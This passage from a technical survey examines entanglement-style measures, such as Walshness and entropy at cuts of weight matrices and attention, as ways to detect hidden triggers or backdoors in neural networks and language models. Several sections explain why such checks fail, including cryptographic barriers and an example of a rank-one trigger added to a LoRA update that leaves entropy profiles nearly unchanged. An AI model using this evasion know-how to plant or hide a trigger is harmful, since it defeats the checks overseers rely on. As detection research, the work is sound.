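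This result holds only if the weights and constants do not grow exponentially with $n$ and the activation has a power series that does not grow too large over the range of values in the network. For tanh, the bound replaces $\tanh R$ with $\tan R$, which becomes infinite at $R=\pi/2$. The theorem does not cover ReLU, which has a corner at zero and therefore no power series there.

Wang then trained networks on the complete table of the paired-bit function, with $2n$ units per layer. The sign of the output was taken as the network's answer, which the theorem doesn't cover. With a quadratic activation and 12 bits, one hidden layer stayed close to chance, two did somewhat better, and three fitted the table exactly. Over the sizes tested, the depth needed grew roughly as $\log n$. With tanh, one hidden layer failed once $n$ was moderately large, but two fitted the table exactly at every size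 tested.

Wang explains the success of tanh with an explicit construction. A tanh unit acts like a threshold when its inputs are large. In the first hidden layer, one unit per pair detects whether both bits are 1. In the second, each unit tests whether the number of such pairs has reached a particular value. Adding these results with alternating signs shows whether the number is even or odd. Changing the activation therefore reduces the required depth from a growing number of hidden layers to two.

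For safety, Walsh complexity has an advantage over entropy. Every parity pattern is 1 or $-1$, so a residual with a Walsh complexity of 0.1 can't change any output by more than 0.1. Walsh complexity also shows the one-string trigger clearly, because adding the trigger to the constant function raises it from 1 to 2 but adds only 0.00002 bits of entropy. But computing Walsh complexity directly requires adding up $2^n$ weights, and the layer-by-layer shortcut already gave a limit of ten million for a small network.

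Paul, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Walshness*, use the sizes of the patterns. Let $p_A$ be the squared weight of pattern $A$, divided by the total, and let $|A|$ be the number of bits in it. The *Walshness* of a function is

$$W_\alpha=\frac1\alpha\ln\sum_A p_A\,e^{\alpha|A|},$$

an average pattern size that counts large patterns more heavily as $\alpha$ increases. It lies between 0 and $n$. For $\alpha=1$ and 20 bits, a constant function has a Walshness of 0, a function that is nonzero on a single string has 12.4, and parity has 20. All three are products, with an entropy of 0 at every cut. The trigger function, which is 1 everywhere and 2 on one string, has a Walshness of only 0.21.

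Minimising Walshness over separate rotations of each input's encoding gives a version that is 0 exactly when the function is a product. Paul and colleagues prove that this minimum limits entropy. If it is at most $n/2$, then at every cut

$$S\le\frac n2\,h\!\left(\frac{W_\alpha}n\right),\qquad h(x)=-x\log_2x-(1-x)\log_2(1-x).$$

With 100 inputs and a Walshness of 5, the entropy is at most 14.3 bits, out of a possible 50. But low entropy does not imply low Walshness. A function that is 1 on the all-zeros and all-ones strings and 0 elsewhere has an entropy of 1 bit at every cut, but its minimal Walshness is $n/2$ for even $n$.

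They also connect Walshness to network size in both directions. A function with a small Walshness $\omega$ has little weight on large patterns, so a network can approximate it by computing only the small ones. This network has a width of $n^{O(\omega)}$ and a depth of order $\log\omega$. It can still be huge. For 100 bits, $\omega=3$, $\alpha=1$ and an error of 1%, it computes all patterns of up to eight bits, about 200 billion of them.

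In the other direction, if the average pattern size is proportional to $n$, the depth must be at least of order $\log n$ for polynomial activations. The lower bound is slightly smaller for standard smooth activations such as tanh. The bound for tanh can't hold with unrestricted weights, because the paired-bit function has an average pattern size of $n/2$ and Wang's construction computes it with two hidden layers.

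### Why a general ceiling is unlikely

Once units act like thresholds, a known obstacle in complexity theory makes a ceiling like Wang's unlikely. Researchers often prove that a class of networks can't compute some function by finding a property that shows a function is too complicated for the class. In 1997, Razborov and Rudich called such a proof *natural* if one can compute the property reasonably fast from a function's full table of outputs and a large share of all functions have it.

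Such proofs conflict with the standard cryptographic assumption that *pseudorandom functions* exist. These functions are easy to compute with a secret key, but without the key no efficient test can distinguish them from random functions. If the class contains pseudorandom functions, checking for the property would be an efficient way to distinguish them, because many random functions have the property and no function in the class does.

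Near-maximal entropy is a property of this kind, because one can compute it from the table with a singular value decomposition and almost every random table has it. Near-maximal rank and near-maximal Walsh complexity are also properties of this kind. So for any class of networks that can compute pseudorandom functions, a general upper bound on any of these measures well below its maximum would contradict the assumption.

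This takes only a few layers. *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers* (2020) explains that the obstacle applies to proofs that deeper threshold circuits are more powerful than circuits of any fixed depth of 4 or more. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) avoids the obstacle by using exact real-valued outputs and a number-theoretic property that isn't a property of truth tables. That approach alone makes no progress on networks with yes-or-no outputs.

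### Entropy that no efficient method can estimate

The natural-proofs argument concerns whole classes of networks. For a single network with known weights, there is a different obstacle, which physicists call *pseudoentanglement*.

Aaronson, Bouland and colleagues (2022), in *Quantum Pseudoentanglement*, build quantum states that have little entanglement but look highly entangled to any efficient observer. They choose a subset of the $2^n$ strings, give each string in it an amplitude of the same size with a pseudorandom sign, and set all other amplitudes to zero. The rank at any cut is at most the size of the subset, so the entropy can be as low as slightly more than $\log n$. If some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, even for quantum computers, then an efficient quantum computer with copies of the state can't distinguish it from a random one, whose entropy is proportional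 to $n$. They also prove that deciding whether a state has bond dimension $\chi$ or is far from every such state takes at least on the order of $\sqrt\chi$ copies.

This construction would not fool someone who can query a network, because almost every query would return zero. An analyst may also have the weights. *Public-key pseudoentanglement and the hardness of learning ground state entanglement structure* (Bouland, Fefferman and colleagues, 2023) addresses both problems. Its tables contain only 1 and $-1$, and the complete program that produces them is public.

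The construction controls the entropy at the middle cut by replacing a high-entropy function $f(i,j)$ of two half-strings with $f(h(i),j)$. The entropy stays high if $h$ sends almost every $i$ to a different value. If $h$ sends many strings to the same value, the function's table of values has many repeated rows, so its rank and entropy fall. The function $h$ multiplies $i$ by a public matrix, rounds the result and scrambles it. This matrix is random in the high-entropy case, and in the low-entropy case it is a product of two thin random matrices plus small errors, with the rounding removing most of their effect.

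Telling the cases apart therefore requires detecting a low-rank matrix under noise. In arithmetic with remainders, this is as hard as *Learning with Errors*, a standard problem in quantum-resistant cryptography. The problem is to distinguish the results of linear equations with small random errors from random numbers. Repeating the replacement at one cut after another gives tables in which every cut along a chain has entropy either proportional to the size of the smaller side or no larger than a power of $\log n$. If Learning with Errors is hard enough, no efficient method can tell which of the two entropies a table has.

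An ordinary program computes the tables, and a classical neural network can do the same arithmetic. So no efficient method can recognise low entropy in every network that has it, even with full access to the weights. A method could still certify some networks and give no answer for the rest. The gap in entropy can't be much wider, because known algorithms for learning tensor trains would detect the difference if the lower entropy were of order $\log n$.

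Entropy can also be hard to estimate for very shallow circuits. *Pseudoentanglement in constant depth* (Gheorghiu, 2026) constructs quantum circuits whose number of layers doesn't grow with the number of qubits, and whose gates act only on neighbours in a grid. In the underlying encoding, each output bit depends on at most three source bits, and each source bit affects at most three output bits. Under a related assumption, even a quantum computer with the full circuit description can't estimate the entropy across one particular cut. The hidden difference in entropy is smaller than in Bouland and colleagues' work, but it still grows faster than $\log n$.

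By contrast, a quantum computer can efficiently test whether a circuit's output is close to a product state. This test would help little with triggers, because the trigger function's table differs from a constant table by only one millionth of its squared weight and so would pass.

### Whether ordinary training produces such functions

These barriers concern the worst case. They rely on functions designed to be difficult, and training a model on text gives no obvious reason for a disguised cryptographic function to appear. Training also has trouble with some functions that are simple to write down. Paul and colleagues trained small tanh networks on the constant function, the single-string function and parity. After 50,000 rounds of training, the error was by far the smallest for the constant function and largest for parity, even though a tensor train with two states computes parity exactly.

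Physics offers a precedent for this optimism. As Bouland and colleagues point out, an efficient algorithm can find a tensor train for the lowest-energy state of any chain of particles with interactions between neighbours and a fixed gap between its two lowest energies. Their entanglement therefore can't be hidden, so the cryptographic constructions must violate at least one of these conditions. A similar condition for trained networks would be very valuable, but only if an analyst could check it. In physics, determining whether a system has such a gap is infeasible in general.

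The reply also relies on nobody trying to hide anything. Cryptographers have proved, under similar assumptions, that in some models a dishonest developer can plant behaviour that no efficient test will detect. The one-string trigger, which needs no cryptography, adds almost no entropy because it affects only one input. This is true whether a developer planted it or training produced it by accident.

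## Measurements of entanglement in data and in the functions networks represent

Researchers have rarely measured the entanglement of an ordinary trained network, and most have measured related quantities instead. Some estimated how strongly the parts of images and texts depend on one another, since a network that models such data well has to reproduce this dependence. Others computed the entropy of networks that physicists use to represent quantum states, nearly always with random weights.

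### Images

In *Entanglement Entropy of Target Functions for Image Classification and Convolutional Neural Network*, Zhang (2017) gives an early argument that image classification needs little entanglement. The target function is 1 on every black-and-white pixel grid that shows, say, a cat, and 0 on all others. Zhang argues that in a reasonable problem, a region of the picture interacts with the rest only through a strip along its border, so the entropy grows no faster than the border's length times the strip's width. Zhang claims to have proved that the entropy grows more slowly than a volume law, and considers an area law very likely for simple problems.

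Much depends on which image-classification problems count as reasonable. Deciding whether the right half of a picture mirrors the left half is also such a problem, and its target is the equality function. On a 28-by-28-pixel grid, the entropy across the middle is therefore 392 bits, although the border between the halves is only 28 pixels long.

Nobody can list every grid that shows a cat, so later studies measured the images themselves. They used *mutual information*, the average number of bits that one part of the data reveals about another:

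$$I(A:B)=H(A)+H(B)-H(A,B),$$

where $H$ is the Shannon entropy. Mutual information limits rank from below. If a table gives the probability $P(a,b)$ of every input and has rank $R$ across the cut, then

$$I(A:B)\le\log_2 R .$$

Dividing each entry by $\sqrt{P(a)P(b)}$ keeps the rank the same and makes the largest singular value 1, so the squared entries sum to at most $R$. That sum is the average over the data of the ratio $P(a,b)/(P(a)P(b))$. Mutual information is the average of the ratio's logarithm, which cannot exceed the logarithm of the ratio's average, so it is at most $\log R$.

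Tensor networks often store square roots of probabilities instead, as quantum states do. Convy, Huggins and colleagues (2021) show in *Mutual Information Scaling for Tensor Network Machine Learning* that the entanglement entropy in such networks is at least the mutual information, provided each pixel takes one of a fixed set of values.

They then estimated the mutual information between a central square of $L$ by $L$ pixels and the rest of a 28 by 28 image. Their method trains a neural network to tell real images from composites, which join the centre of one image to the surroundings of another. The average log-odds that the network assigns to real images is an estimate of the mutual information. On artificial Gaussian data with known mutual information, the method usually recovered the shape of the curve, but it underestimated the values in every area-law example.

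For 700,000 small greyscale photographs from the Tiny Images collection, the estimate grew roughly in proportion to $L$ up to about 18 pixels, as an area law predicts. For MNIST's 70,000 handwritten digits, it followed no clear pattern. As a check, Convy and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to each set. A Gaussian describes only correlations between pairs of pixels, yet it gave about five times as much mutual information as the neural network, so the neural estimates were probably far too low. The Gaussian estimates grew linearly with $L$ almost to the edge for Tiny Images and up to about 15 pixels for MNIST.

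Lu, Kanász-Nagy and colleagues (2021), in *Tensor networks and efficient descriptions of classical data*, also cut images into a top and a bottom part. The border is the same length wherever the cut is, so under an area law the mutual information between the parts should level off as the cut nears the middle. It levelled off in MNIST but kept growing in Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of animals and vehicles), although the curves for central squares were straight. Lu and colleagues conclude that more natural images may exceed an area law.

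The two studies thus disagree about which images follow an area law most clearly. They used different cuts and estimators, and Lu and colleagues shifted their images at random to remove the effect of blank edges. The images are also at most 32 pixels per side, which makes it hard to tell one growth pattern from another.

### Text

Text has much stronger long-range dependence. Lu and colleagues took passages of 50, 100 and 200 words from WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles with about two million tokens. They replaced each word with 50 numbers that reflect the contexts where it usually appears. The mutual information between the first $L$ words and the rest grew as $L^{0.82}$ for small $L$, close to a volume law. The whole curve resembled the curve expected if every word were equally correlated with every other.

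*L²M* (Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues, 2025) points out an inconsistency in the estimates. The first 50 words appeared to share more information with the next 50 than with the next 150, which is impossible because the next 150 include the next 50. The paper attributes the error to a bias that depends on the number of dimensions.

Their own method uses a large language model as the estimator. It compares how well the model predicts the second half of a passage with and without the first half:

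$$I\approx\text{average of }\bigl[\log_2 q(\text{second}\mid\text{first})-\log_2 q(\text{second})\bigr],$$

where $q$ is the model's probability. With Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B as the model, the mutual information grew as a power of the passage length over thousands of tokens, both in books published before 1919 and in Wikipedia. Smaller LLaMA models and DeepSeek V3 gave similar results. The estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound, because the model makes errors in both terms and these only partly cancel. Chen and colleagues think that it understates the exponent. Earlier estimates of the exponent ranged from about 0.5, for passages of up to 100 characters, to about 0.95, from compression programs applied to millions of tokens.

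The mutual information between pairs of words does not determine how the mutual information between halves of a text grows with its length. Earlier work found that the mutual information between two words falls as a power of the distance between them, as it does in physical systems at a phase transition. In one dimension, the mutual information between halves of such a system grows only logarithmically, and some researchers inferred that the same is true of language. Chen and colleagues use two families of Gaussian sequences with the same decay between pairs to show that this inference fails. The mutual information between halves grows as a power of the length in one family and logarithmically in the other. A simpler example is a text that repeats one randomly chosen token. Each token determines every other at any distance, but the two halves share no more information than two neighbouring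 tokens do.

By the inequality above, a tensor train that assigns accurate probabilities to whole texts in reading order needs a bond dimension of at least $2^{I}$. If $I$ grows as a power of the text's length, the bond dimension must grow faster than any power of the length. A cap on the rank of a whole language model would therefore have to be high enough to allow all the ordinary dependence in text, so it would be a poor way to rule out triggers.

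### Data that suit local networks

Dependence between inputs also affects which networks can learn the data. Alexander, De La Vega and colleagues prove this for a tree-shaped tensor network in *What Makes Data Suitable for a Locally Connected Neural Network?* (2023). This network is equivalent to a tensor-based network that combines neighbouring inputs in pairs. They use the data distribution to define the table that such a network must approximate to predict well. They then consider the cuts made by repeatedly halving the row of inputs. With eight inputs, these cuts separate 1–4 from 5–8, then 1–2 from the rest, and so on down to single inputs.

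If a network with $R$ channels fits the table closely, the entropy at each of these cuts cannot be much more than $\log_2 R$. Conversely, if the entropy is low enough at every cut, some network with $R$ channels must fit closely. After the $R$ largest terms at a cut, every remaining $p_k$ is at most $1/R$, so it contributes at least $p_k\log_2 R$ to the entropy $S$. Dropping these remaining terms therefore loses at most a fraction $S/\log_2 R$ of the squared weight, but the losses can add up over all the cuts. With 1,024 inputs and 4,096 channels, there are about 2,000 cuts, and keeping the total loss below 1% by this argument requires an entropy of no more than about 0.00006 bits at each, whereas a close fit implies only that the entropy at each is not much more than 12 bits.

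Alexander and colleagues trained ordinary convolutional networks, recurrent networks and networks whose attention reaches only nearby inputs. Accuracy was lower on data with more entanglement at these cuts. They measured this entanglement in the data, not in the trained networks.

The theorem also suggests rearranging the inputs so that strongly dependent ones are close together. Searching for the arrangement with the lowest entanglement would take too long, so Alexander and colleagues use correlations between features as a substitute. They divide the features into two equal groups with as little correlation between the groups as possible, then divide each group the same way until only single features remain. This is a standard graph problem with fast approximate methods. The new order substantially improved the accuracy of all three kinds of network and outperformed an earlier rearrangement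 method designed for convolutional networks.

An analyst could use the same idea to look for an input order that gives a network's residual a small bond dimension. But correlations between pairs can miss important dependence. If one bit is the parity of two random bits, no two of the three are correlated, yet any two determine the third.

### What a predictor has to remember

The size of a language model's record of the text so far, such as its hidden values or key–value cache, also limits the mutual information it can reproduce. Chen and colleagues prove that the mutual information between the halves of a text, as the model represents it, is at most a constant times the number of values in this record, plus the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

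They tested this by training GPT-2-style transformers and Mamba models, whose record, unlike a transformer's, has a fixed size. On artificial sequences with power-law mutual information, the transformers predicted equally well at all lengths, while small Mamba models got worse as the sequences grew. On old books, a transformer with 125 million parameters and a Mamba model with 130 million did about equally well early in a 4,096-token passage, but the transformer did better later on. Such experiments measure prediction, not how much of its record a model uses.

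Mutual information is only a lower bound on the memory that prediction requires. Suppose the past is a string of ten random bits, read as a whole number $a$ from 0 to 1,023, and the future is a single bit that equals 1 with probability

$$p(a)=\frac{a+\tfrac12}{1024}.$$

The mutual information is only about 0.28 bits, but each of the 1,024 pasts gives a different prediction, so an exact predictor needs 10 bits of memory to distinguish them. With 20 random bits in the past, and the formula adjusted to match, the mutual information is still about 0.28 bits, but the required memory rises to 20 bits.

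Physicists who study prediction put all pasts that give the same predictions into one group, and call the entropy of these groups the *statistical complexity* of a process. The *crypticity* is the statistical complexity minus the mutual information between past and future. In the ten-bit example, the statistical complexity is 10 bits and the crypticity is about 9.7 bits. The rank across the cut is only 2, because two numbers, $1-p$ and $p$, describe each prediction. A small rank can therefore occur with a large memory, as it did in the two-state automaton that recorded its entire input.

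Exact prediction requires all ten bits, but a predictor that stores only the first three loses less than 0.01 bits of accuracy on average. Training would therefore do little to make a network store the other seven.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for such memories in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and produce a symbol at each step. An ideal observer of a model with three hidden states keeps three probabilities, one per state, and updates them after every symbol. Because the probabilities sum to 1, they describe a point in a triangle, so the predicted memory has two dimensions. This memory is equivalent to the state of a weighted automaton with bond dimension 3, after normalisation removes one dimension.

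Using linear regression, Shai and colleagues found a plane in the transformer's activations where the points formed the predicted fractal, so the dimension also matched the prediction. For another process, in which some distinct memories give the same prediction for the next symbol, they could see the predicted arrangement only by combining activations from several layers.

This is good evidence that transformers learn the memory they need, but it doesn't put an upper limit on what they store. The regression only tests whether the predicted coordinates are present, so it would have worked just as well if the other dimensions of the activations had held something unrelated to prediction.

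### Networks as quantum states

Physicists have measured the entropy of networks more directly, because they use the output as a table of amplitudes. They can compute the whole table if there are few enough inputs.

Passetti and Kennes (2023), in *Entanglement transition in deep neural quantum states*, studied entanglement in quantum states represented by feedforward networks. They drew the weights at random and varied their typical size, $\sigma_w$, measured relative to the width of the layers. Small weights make different inputs more alike with every layer, until the output barely depends on the input, while large weights make similar inputs less alike.

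Passetti and Kennes averaged each result over 1,000 random, untrained networks. In networks of 20 layers, the entropy between the two halves of the input levelled off with input length when $\sigma_w$ was below about 1.4, as under an area law. Above that value, the entropy grew in proportion to input length. It was highest when $\sigma_w$ was near 1.5, where it almost equalled the entropy of a completely random table, and this peak rose with more layers.

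*Entanglement and optimization within autoregressive neural quantum states* measures entanglement in random recurrent networks and transformers using the Rényi entropy $S_2$. For recurrent networks with 20 two-valued inputs and a softmax output, $S_2$ peaked at about half its maximum possible value at intermediate weight sizes. It was near zero for very small weights, which make all outputs equal, and for very large ones, which make softmax assign almost all the probability to a single string. Normalising with squares instead of exponentials removed the decline at large weights.

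The activation function also affected how entropy grew with input length. With 40 hidden values and up to 256 inputs, networks without a nonlinear activation in their recurrent step had entropies that levelled off or grew slowly. With tanh, the entropy grew as a power of the length for fairly small weights, with exponents between about 0.61 and 0.78, and almost in proportion to the length for larger weights. Data from only up to 32 inputs would have suggested a volume law for all of these networks. Longer inputs ruled this out for the smaller weights, and even the nearly proportional growth for larger weights could level off beyond 256 inputs.

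The study also replaced softmax attention in random transformers with a mixing pattern that does not depend on the inputs, and the peak entropy was about five times higher. Softmax may explain much of this difference, but the two designs also differ in other ways.

The study trained networks only to find the lowest-energy states of particle chains, and recorded how long this took. Recurrent networks learned fastest when their initial weights were somewhat smaller than those at the entropy peak. The authors suspect that the size of the weights affects both entropy and learning speed, and that entropy does not itself speed up learning. A network that has learned such a state should have roughly that state's entropy, whatever its initial entropy, so measurements on random networks are a poor guide to trained ones.

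### From the data to the trained network

Even accurate measurements of the data would not determine a trained network's entanglement, because very different functions can fit the same data. Martyn, Vidal and colleagues (2020) show this with MNIST in *Entanglement and tensor networks for supervised image classification*. They asked what function an earlier tensor train, with a bond dimension of 120, had learned when it classified 99.03% of the test digits correctly. One plausible candidate was a sum of product functions, one for each training image, each responding strongly to images close to its own training image.

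They computed the singular values of this sum between the top and bottom halves of the grid, using up to 1,280 images of the digit 3. The values were almost equal, so a good approximation needs about as many terms as there are images. The successful classifier must therefore have learned a much less entangled function.

The singular values are flat because different images' product functions barely overlap. The overlap between two of these functions is a product over pixels, so an overlap of 0.98 at a typical pixel shrinks to about 0.0004 over the 392 pixels of half an image. Nearly every image therefore adds an independent term, and the entropy is close to the logarithm of the number of images, about 10.3 bits for 1,280. Convy and colleagues point out that this figure reflects the sample size, regardless of what the images show.

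Martyn and colleagues then went to the opposite extreme with a model whose scores had no entanglement between blocks of 2 by 2 pixels, because each digit's score was a product of one function per block. After training, the model classified 99.97% of the training images correctly, but only 94.69% of the test images. The decisions made from these scores may still have a higher rank than the scores themselves.

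Low entanglement in the data means that a small model could suffice, but it doesn't guarantee that training will produce one. Suppose an input consists of a switch bit and two ten-bit strings, and in all the training data the switch is 0 and the correct output is 1. A network could fit this data perfectly by returning 1 when the switch is 0 and otherwise computing the paired-bit function, with one bit of each pair in each string. The entropy between the two strings is zero when calculated over only the training inputs. When all inputs are weighted equally, it is about 6 bits, and the rank is 1,024.

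A sample can also miss rare dependence in the data. Suppose that in one text in a million, ten bits from the first half reappear in the second. This raises the mutual information by at most 0.00003 bits, and a sample of 70,000 texts has a 93% chance of containing no such text. Strong dependence is hard to measure too, because estimators that guarantee a lower bound on mutual information cannot give a value much above the logarithm of the sample size. Convy and colleagues calculate that such an estimator would need about $10^{21}$ images to measure the mutual information they inferred for Tiny Images.

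## Measurements on the weights of language models

A language model has too many possible inputs for anyone to tabulate its function, but its weights are a finite list of numbers, so anyone who has them can compute their ranks and entropies exactly. Researchers have done so mainly to shrink models or compare ways of training them. The results describe how a model's parameters are organised, which is only loosely connected to what the model computes.

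### A weight matrix as a chain of small tables

Most of a transformer's parameters sit in large matrices that multiply a vector of activations. To write such a matrix as a tensor train, one splits each row number and each column number into several digits. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026) uses as an example a matrix from Meta's LLaMA-3-8B with 14,336 rows and 4,096 columns. Each of the model's 32 layers contains a matrix of this size.

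Because $14{,}336=8\times14\times16\times8$ and $4{,}096=8\times8\times8\times8$, four digits $i_1,\dots,i_4$ specify the row and four digits $j_1,\dots,j_4$ specify the column. Each small table takes one digit of each kind:

$$W_{ij}=\sum_{\alpha_1,\alpha_2,\alpha_3}T^1_{\alpha_1}(i_1,j_1)\,T^2_{\alpha_1\alpha_2}(i_2,j_2)\,T^3_{\alpha_2\alpha_3}(i_3,j_3)\,T^4_{\alpha_3}(i_4,j_4).$$

Physicists call this a *matrix product operator*. If all three links have bond dimension $R$, the four tables hold $64R$, $112R^2$, $128R^2$ and $64R$ numbers. At $R=64$ the total is 991,232, about 1/59 of the 58,720,256 numbers in the original matrix.

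The pair $(i_1,j_1)$ has only 64 settings, so the first link never needs a bond dimension above 64, and the same is true of the last link. The middle link can need up to 7,168, so setting $R=64$ truncates only the middle link. If that link needs a bond dimension above about 3,800, the chain takes more memory than the matrix it replaces.

These bond dimensions differ from the ordinary rank of the matrix, which comes from a cut between all the row digits and all the column digits. The 4,096 by 4,096 identity matrix, which is the table of the equality function, has full ordinary rank, but pairing row digits with column digits lowers its bond dimension to 1. Conversely, a matrix $uv^{\mathsf T}$ built from two random vectors has an ordinary rank of 1, but its middle link has a bond dimension of 4,096, the maximum for a matrix of that size. Hamreras, Singh and Orus (2025), in *Tensorization is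 a powerful but underexplored tool for compression and interpretability*, also warn that the two kinds of rank are not directly related.

The bond dimension also depends on the order of the rows and columns. Randomly shuffling the rows of the identity matrix raises the bond dimension needed at the middle link from 1 to roughly 2,200. In the LLaMA layer, the 14,336 rows correspond to hidden units, whose order is arbitrary. Reordering these units, with matching changes to the two matrices that feed them, can change the bond dimension considerably without changing the model's output on any input, so the bond dimension is not a property of the function the model computes. Tarasov and colleagues mention a compression method that uses this freedom to reorder rows and columns before factorising.

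### Entropy of fine-tuning updates

The most detailed measurements of entropy in language-model weights come from Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Entanglement in the Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on Tulu 3, a dataset for following instructions, and OpenThoughts3, a dataset for reasoning. By default they used 5,000 examples and kept 5% for testing.

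They compared three methods. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) freezes the original matrix and adds an update

$$\Delta W=\frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA,$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ sets the scale. The default was $r=256$ and $\alpha=16$, applied only to the matrices that produce queries and values. The third method replaces $A$ with a short tensor train.

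To measure entropy, Chen and colleagues factored the numbers of rows and columns in $\Delta W$ into primes. A 2,048 by 2,048 update becomes a table with 22 two-valued indices, 11 for the row followed by 11 for the column. They then computed the singular values at each of the 21 cuts between neighboring indices and applied the usual entropy formula to them. They stress that "entanglement" is only a mathematical analogy here.

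At most of the cuts, the entropy grew roughly in proportion to the number of indices on the shorter side, a pattern called a volume law. It dipped around the middle, forming an "entanglement valley". For LoRA, this valley follows from its design. The middle cut separates rows from columns, and the update has rank at most 256 there, so its entropy is at most 8 bits out of a possible 11. In the default setting, the valley deepened during LoRA training. Full fine-tuning also started with a valley, but it became shallower and almost disappeared in the value matrices.

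The volume law away from the middle is weak evidence of learned structure, because a matrix of random numbers has nearly the same profile. For example, the cut after the first three row indices divides the 2,048 rows into eight blocks of 256, and the entropy is close to its maximum of 3 bits whenever the blocks are uncorrelated and similar in overall magnitude. However, Chen and colleagues found that the detailed distribution of singular values differed from that of a random matrix, so the updates have some structure that the entropy does not capture.

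Early in training, a higher LoRA rank gave a higher entropy, but after 1,000 steps, raising the rank beyond a moderate value no longer increased the entropy. Raising $\alpha$ from 16 to 256 made the valley shallower. Models with quite different profiles still reached similar test losses.

### Entropy of attention matrices

Chen and colleagues also measured attention matrices, which depend on the input as well as the weights. For a text of $T$ tokens, each attention head produces a $T$ by $T$ matrix that specifies how much each token draws on each other token. With 1,024 tokens, the matrix has $2^{20}$ entries, which can be labeled by 20 two-valued indices.

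The entropies were far below their maximum and barely changed during training. Moderate changes to $\alpha$ made little difference, but at $\alpha=4{,}096$ the entropy of several heads rose sharply. Chen and colleagues compare this stability to the no-hair theorem for black holes, according to which a few numbers describe a black hole regardless of what formed it. They suggest that attention smooths out the differences between fine-tuning methods, which would help to explain why LoRA works so well.

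Part of the low entropy comes from the causal mask, which prevents tokens from attending to later ones and so sets almost half of each matrix to zero. When Chen and colleagues recomputed the matrices without the mask, the entropy rose substantially in some heads and stayed almost the same in others.

They also prove a theorem about how the entropy of an attention matrix $A$ grows with the length of the text. It assumes that

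$$A=\frac1T\,\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\mathsf T}+A^{\perp},$$

where the first term spreads attention evenly over all tokens and $A^{\perp}$ behaves like random noise. The first term has a singular value of 1. The noise has about $T$ singular values of order $1/\sqrt T$, and their squares sum to a constant $\sigma^2$. After normalisation, the even term has a share $1/(1+\sigma^2)$ of the squared weight, and about $T$ tiny terms divide the rest. Each tiny term has a share of order $1/T$, so its logarithm contributes $\log T$, and in total

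$$S(A)=\frac{\sigma^2}{1+\sigma^2}\log T+\text{constant}+o(1).$$

For $\sigma=1$ and 1,024 tokens, this gives about 5.6 bits out of a possible 10. The Rényi entropy $S_2$ stays near 2 bits however long the text is.

The theorem assumes a randomly initialised layer without a causal mask, whose token vectors are orthogonal to one another. A trained language model satisfies none of these conditions. The theorem also concerns the cut between rows and columns as texts get longer, whereas the measured curves come from moving the cut through matrices of a fixed size, so they do not test the theorem.

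The contrast between a volume law in the weights and an area law with a logarithmic correction in attention arises partly because Chen and colleagues measure size in different units. For weight updates they use the number of two-valued indices, and for attention they use the number of tokens, $T$, which corresponds to only $\log_2T$ indices on each side. An entropy proportional to $\log T$ is therefore proportional to the number of indices, which they would call a volume law in a weight matrix.

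### Whether these entropies reflect what a model has learned

The profiles looked alike for instruction-following and reasoning data, and for the small and the large model, so none of these results distinguishes one learned skill from another. The profiles varied with the tuning method, the rank, the scale and the number of training steps, and Chen and colleagues therefore propose entropy as a guide for choosing such settings.

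A concealed behaviour could easily leave these profiles almost unchanged. Suppose someone adds a rank-one term to a LoRA update of rank 255, orthogonal to the rest and with a thousandth of the total squared weight. The entropy at the middle cut changes by about 0.01 bits at most. If the new term has an effect only when a trigger is present, the attention matrices on ordinary text don't change at all. Attention entropy hardly changed while the models were learning a new dataset, so it is unlikely to reveal one extra response.

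A better experiment would be to train several models with the same settings, plant a trigger in half of them, and test whether the profiles separate the two groups. Even a clear separation would show only that profiles can be used to detect that kind of trigger.

### Bond indices as places to look

Hamreras and colleagues propose a different use for tensor trains in interpretability. When a weight matrix is written as a tensor train, a vector can be multiplied by one small table at a time. They show that the layer is then equivalent to a stack of sparse linear layers. The values passed along the links are intermediate results that ordinary matrix multiplication doesn't produce, and an analyst can study them in the same way as neurons. Two of the three authors work at Multiverse Computing, which sells tensor-network compression, so they have a commercial interest in the method.

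These intermediate values are not unique, because different small tables can represent the same layer. Hamreras and colleagues see this as an advantage because it offers several views of the same calculation. But a feature visible in one view may be absent from another, so an analyst needs a reason to prefer a particular view.

One experiment tested the idea on handwritten digits from MNIST, using a network that included a layer of two small tables joined by a link with 32 values. Each value's score was the largest share of a single digit among the 100 images with the highest activations and the 100 with the lowest. The scores averaged 83%, and some reached 100%. Replacing the two tables with two ordinary linear layers, also with 32 values between them, raised the average to 93% with almost the same test accuracy, so the tensor structure had not made the values more specific to one digit.

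The experiment used a bond dimension of 32, the largest this layer can use, so it involved no truncation. The two tables hold 3,072 numbers, while a single ordinary matrix would need only 2,048. In a further test with bond dimensions from 10 to 32, Hamreras and colleagues found no clear relationship between bond dimension and how specific the values were.

They concede that all their experiments are at the scale of MNIST and that they have not yet shown benefits for larger models. They now claim only that tensor trains provide additional objects to analyse, and leave open whether these lead to more stable or causally meaningful explanations. The proposal does not limit what the layer computes, because the link values describe the calculation in more detail without excluding any part of it.

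### Compressing a whole model

Compression experiments bear more directly on hidden computation, because they remove weights and check whether the model still works. In *CompactifAI*, Tomut, Jahromi and colleagues (2024) replaced weight matrices in the attention and feed-forward layers of Meta's LLaMA-2 7B with matrix product operators. Most of the researchers worked at Multiverse Computing, which markets the method under the same name.

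Tomut and colleagues measured how sensitive each layer was to truncation and found that later layers tolerated it better. After truncating the matrices, they retrained the model for less than one pass through the data, a step they call healing, which left a model with 2.1 billion parameters. For an even smaller version, they stored the matrices they had not truncated with 4 bits per number. They compared both compressed models with the original and with a version that only used 4-bit numbers. The benchmark scores are percentages.

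| | Original | 4-bit only | Tensor trains | Tensor trains and 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion | 7 billion | 2.1 billion | 2.1 billion |
| Memory | 27.1 GB | 3.4 GB | 4.1 GB | 2.1 GB |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 46.41 | 45.53 | 45.32 | 44.16 |
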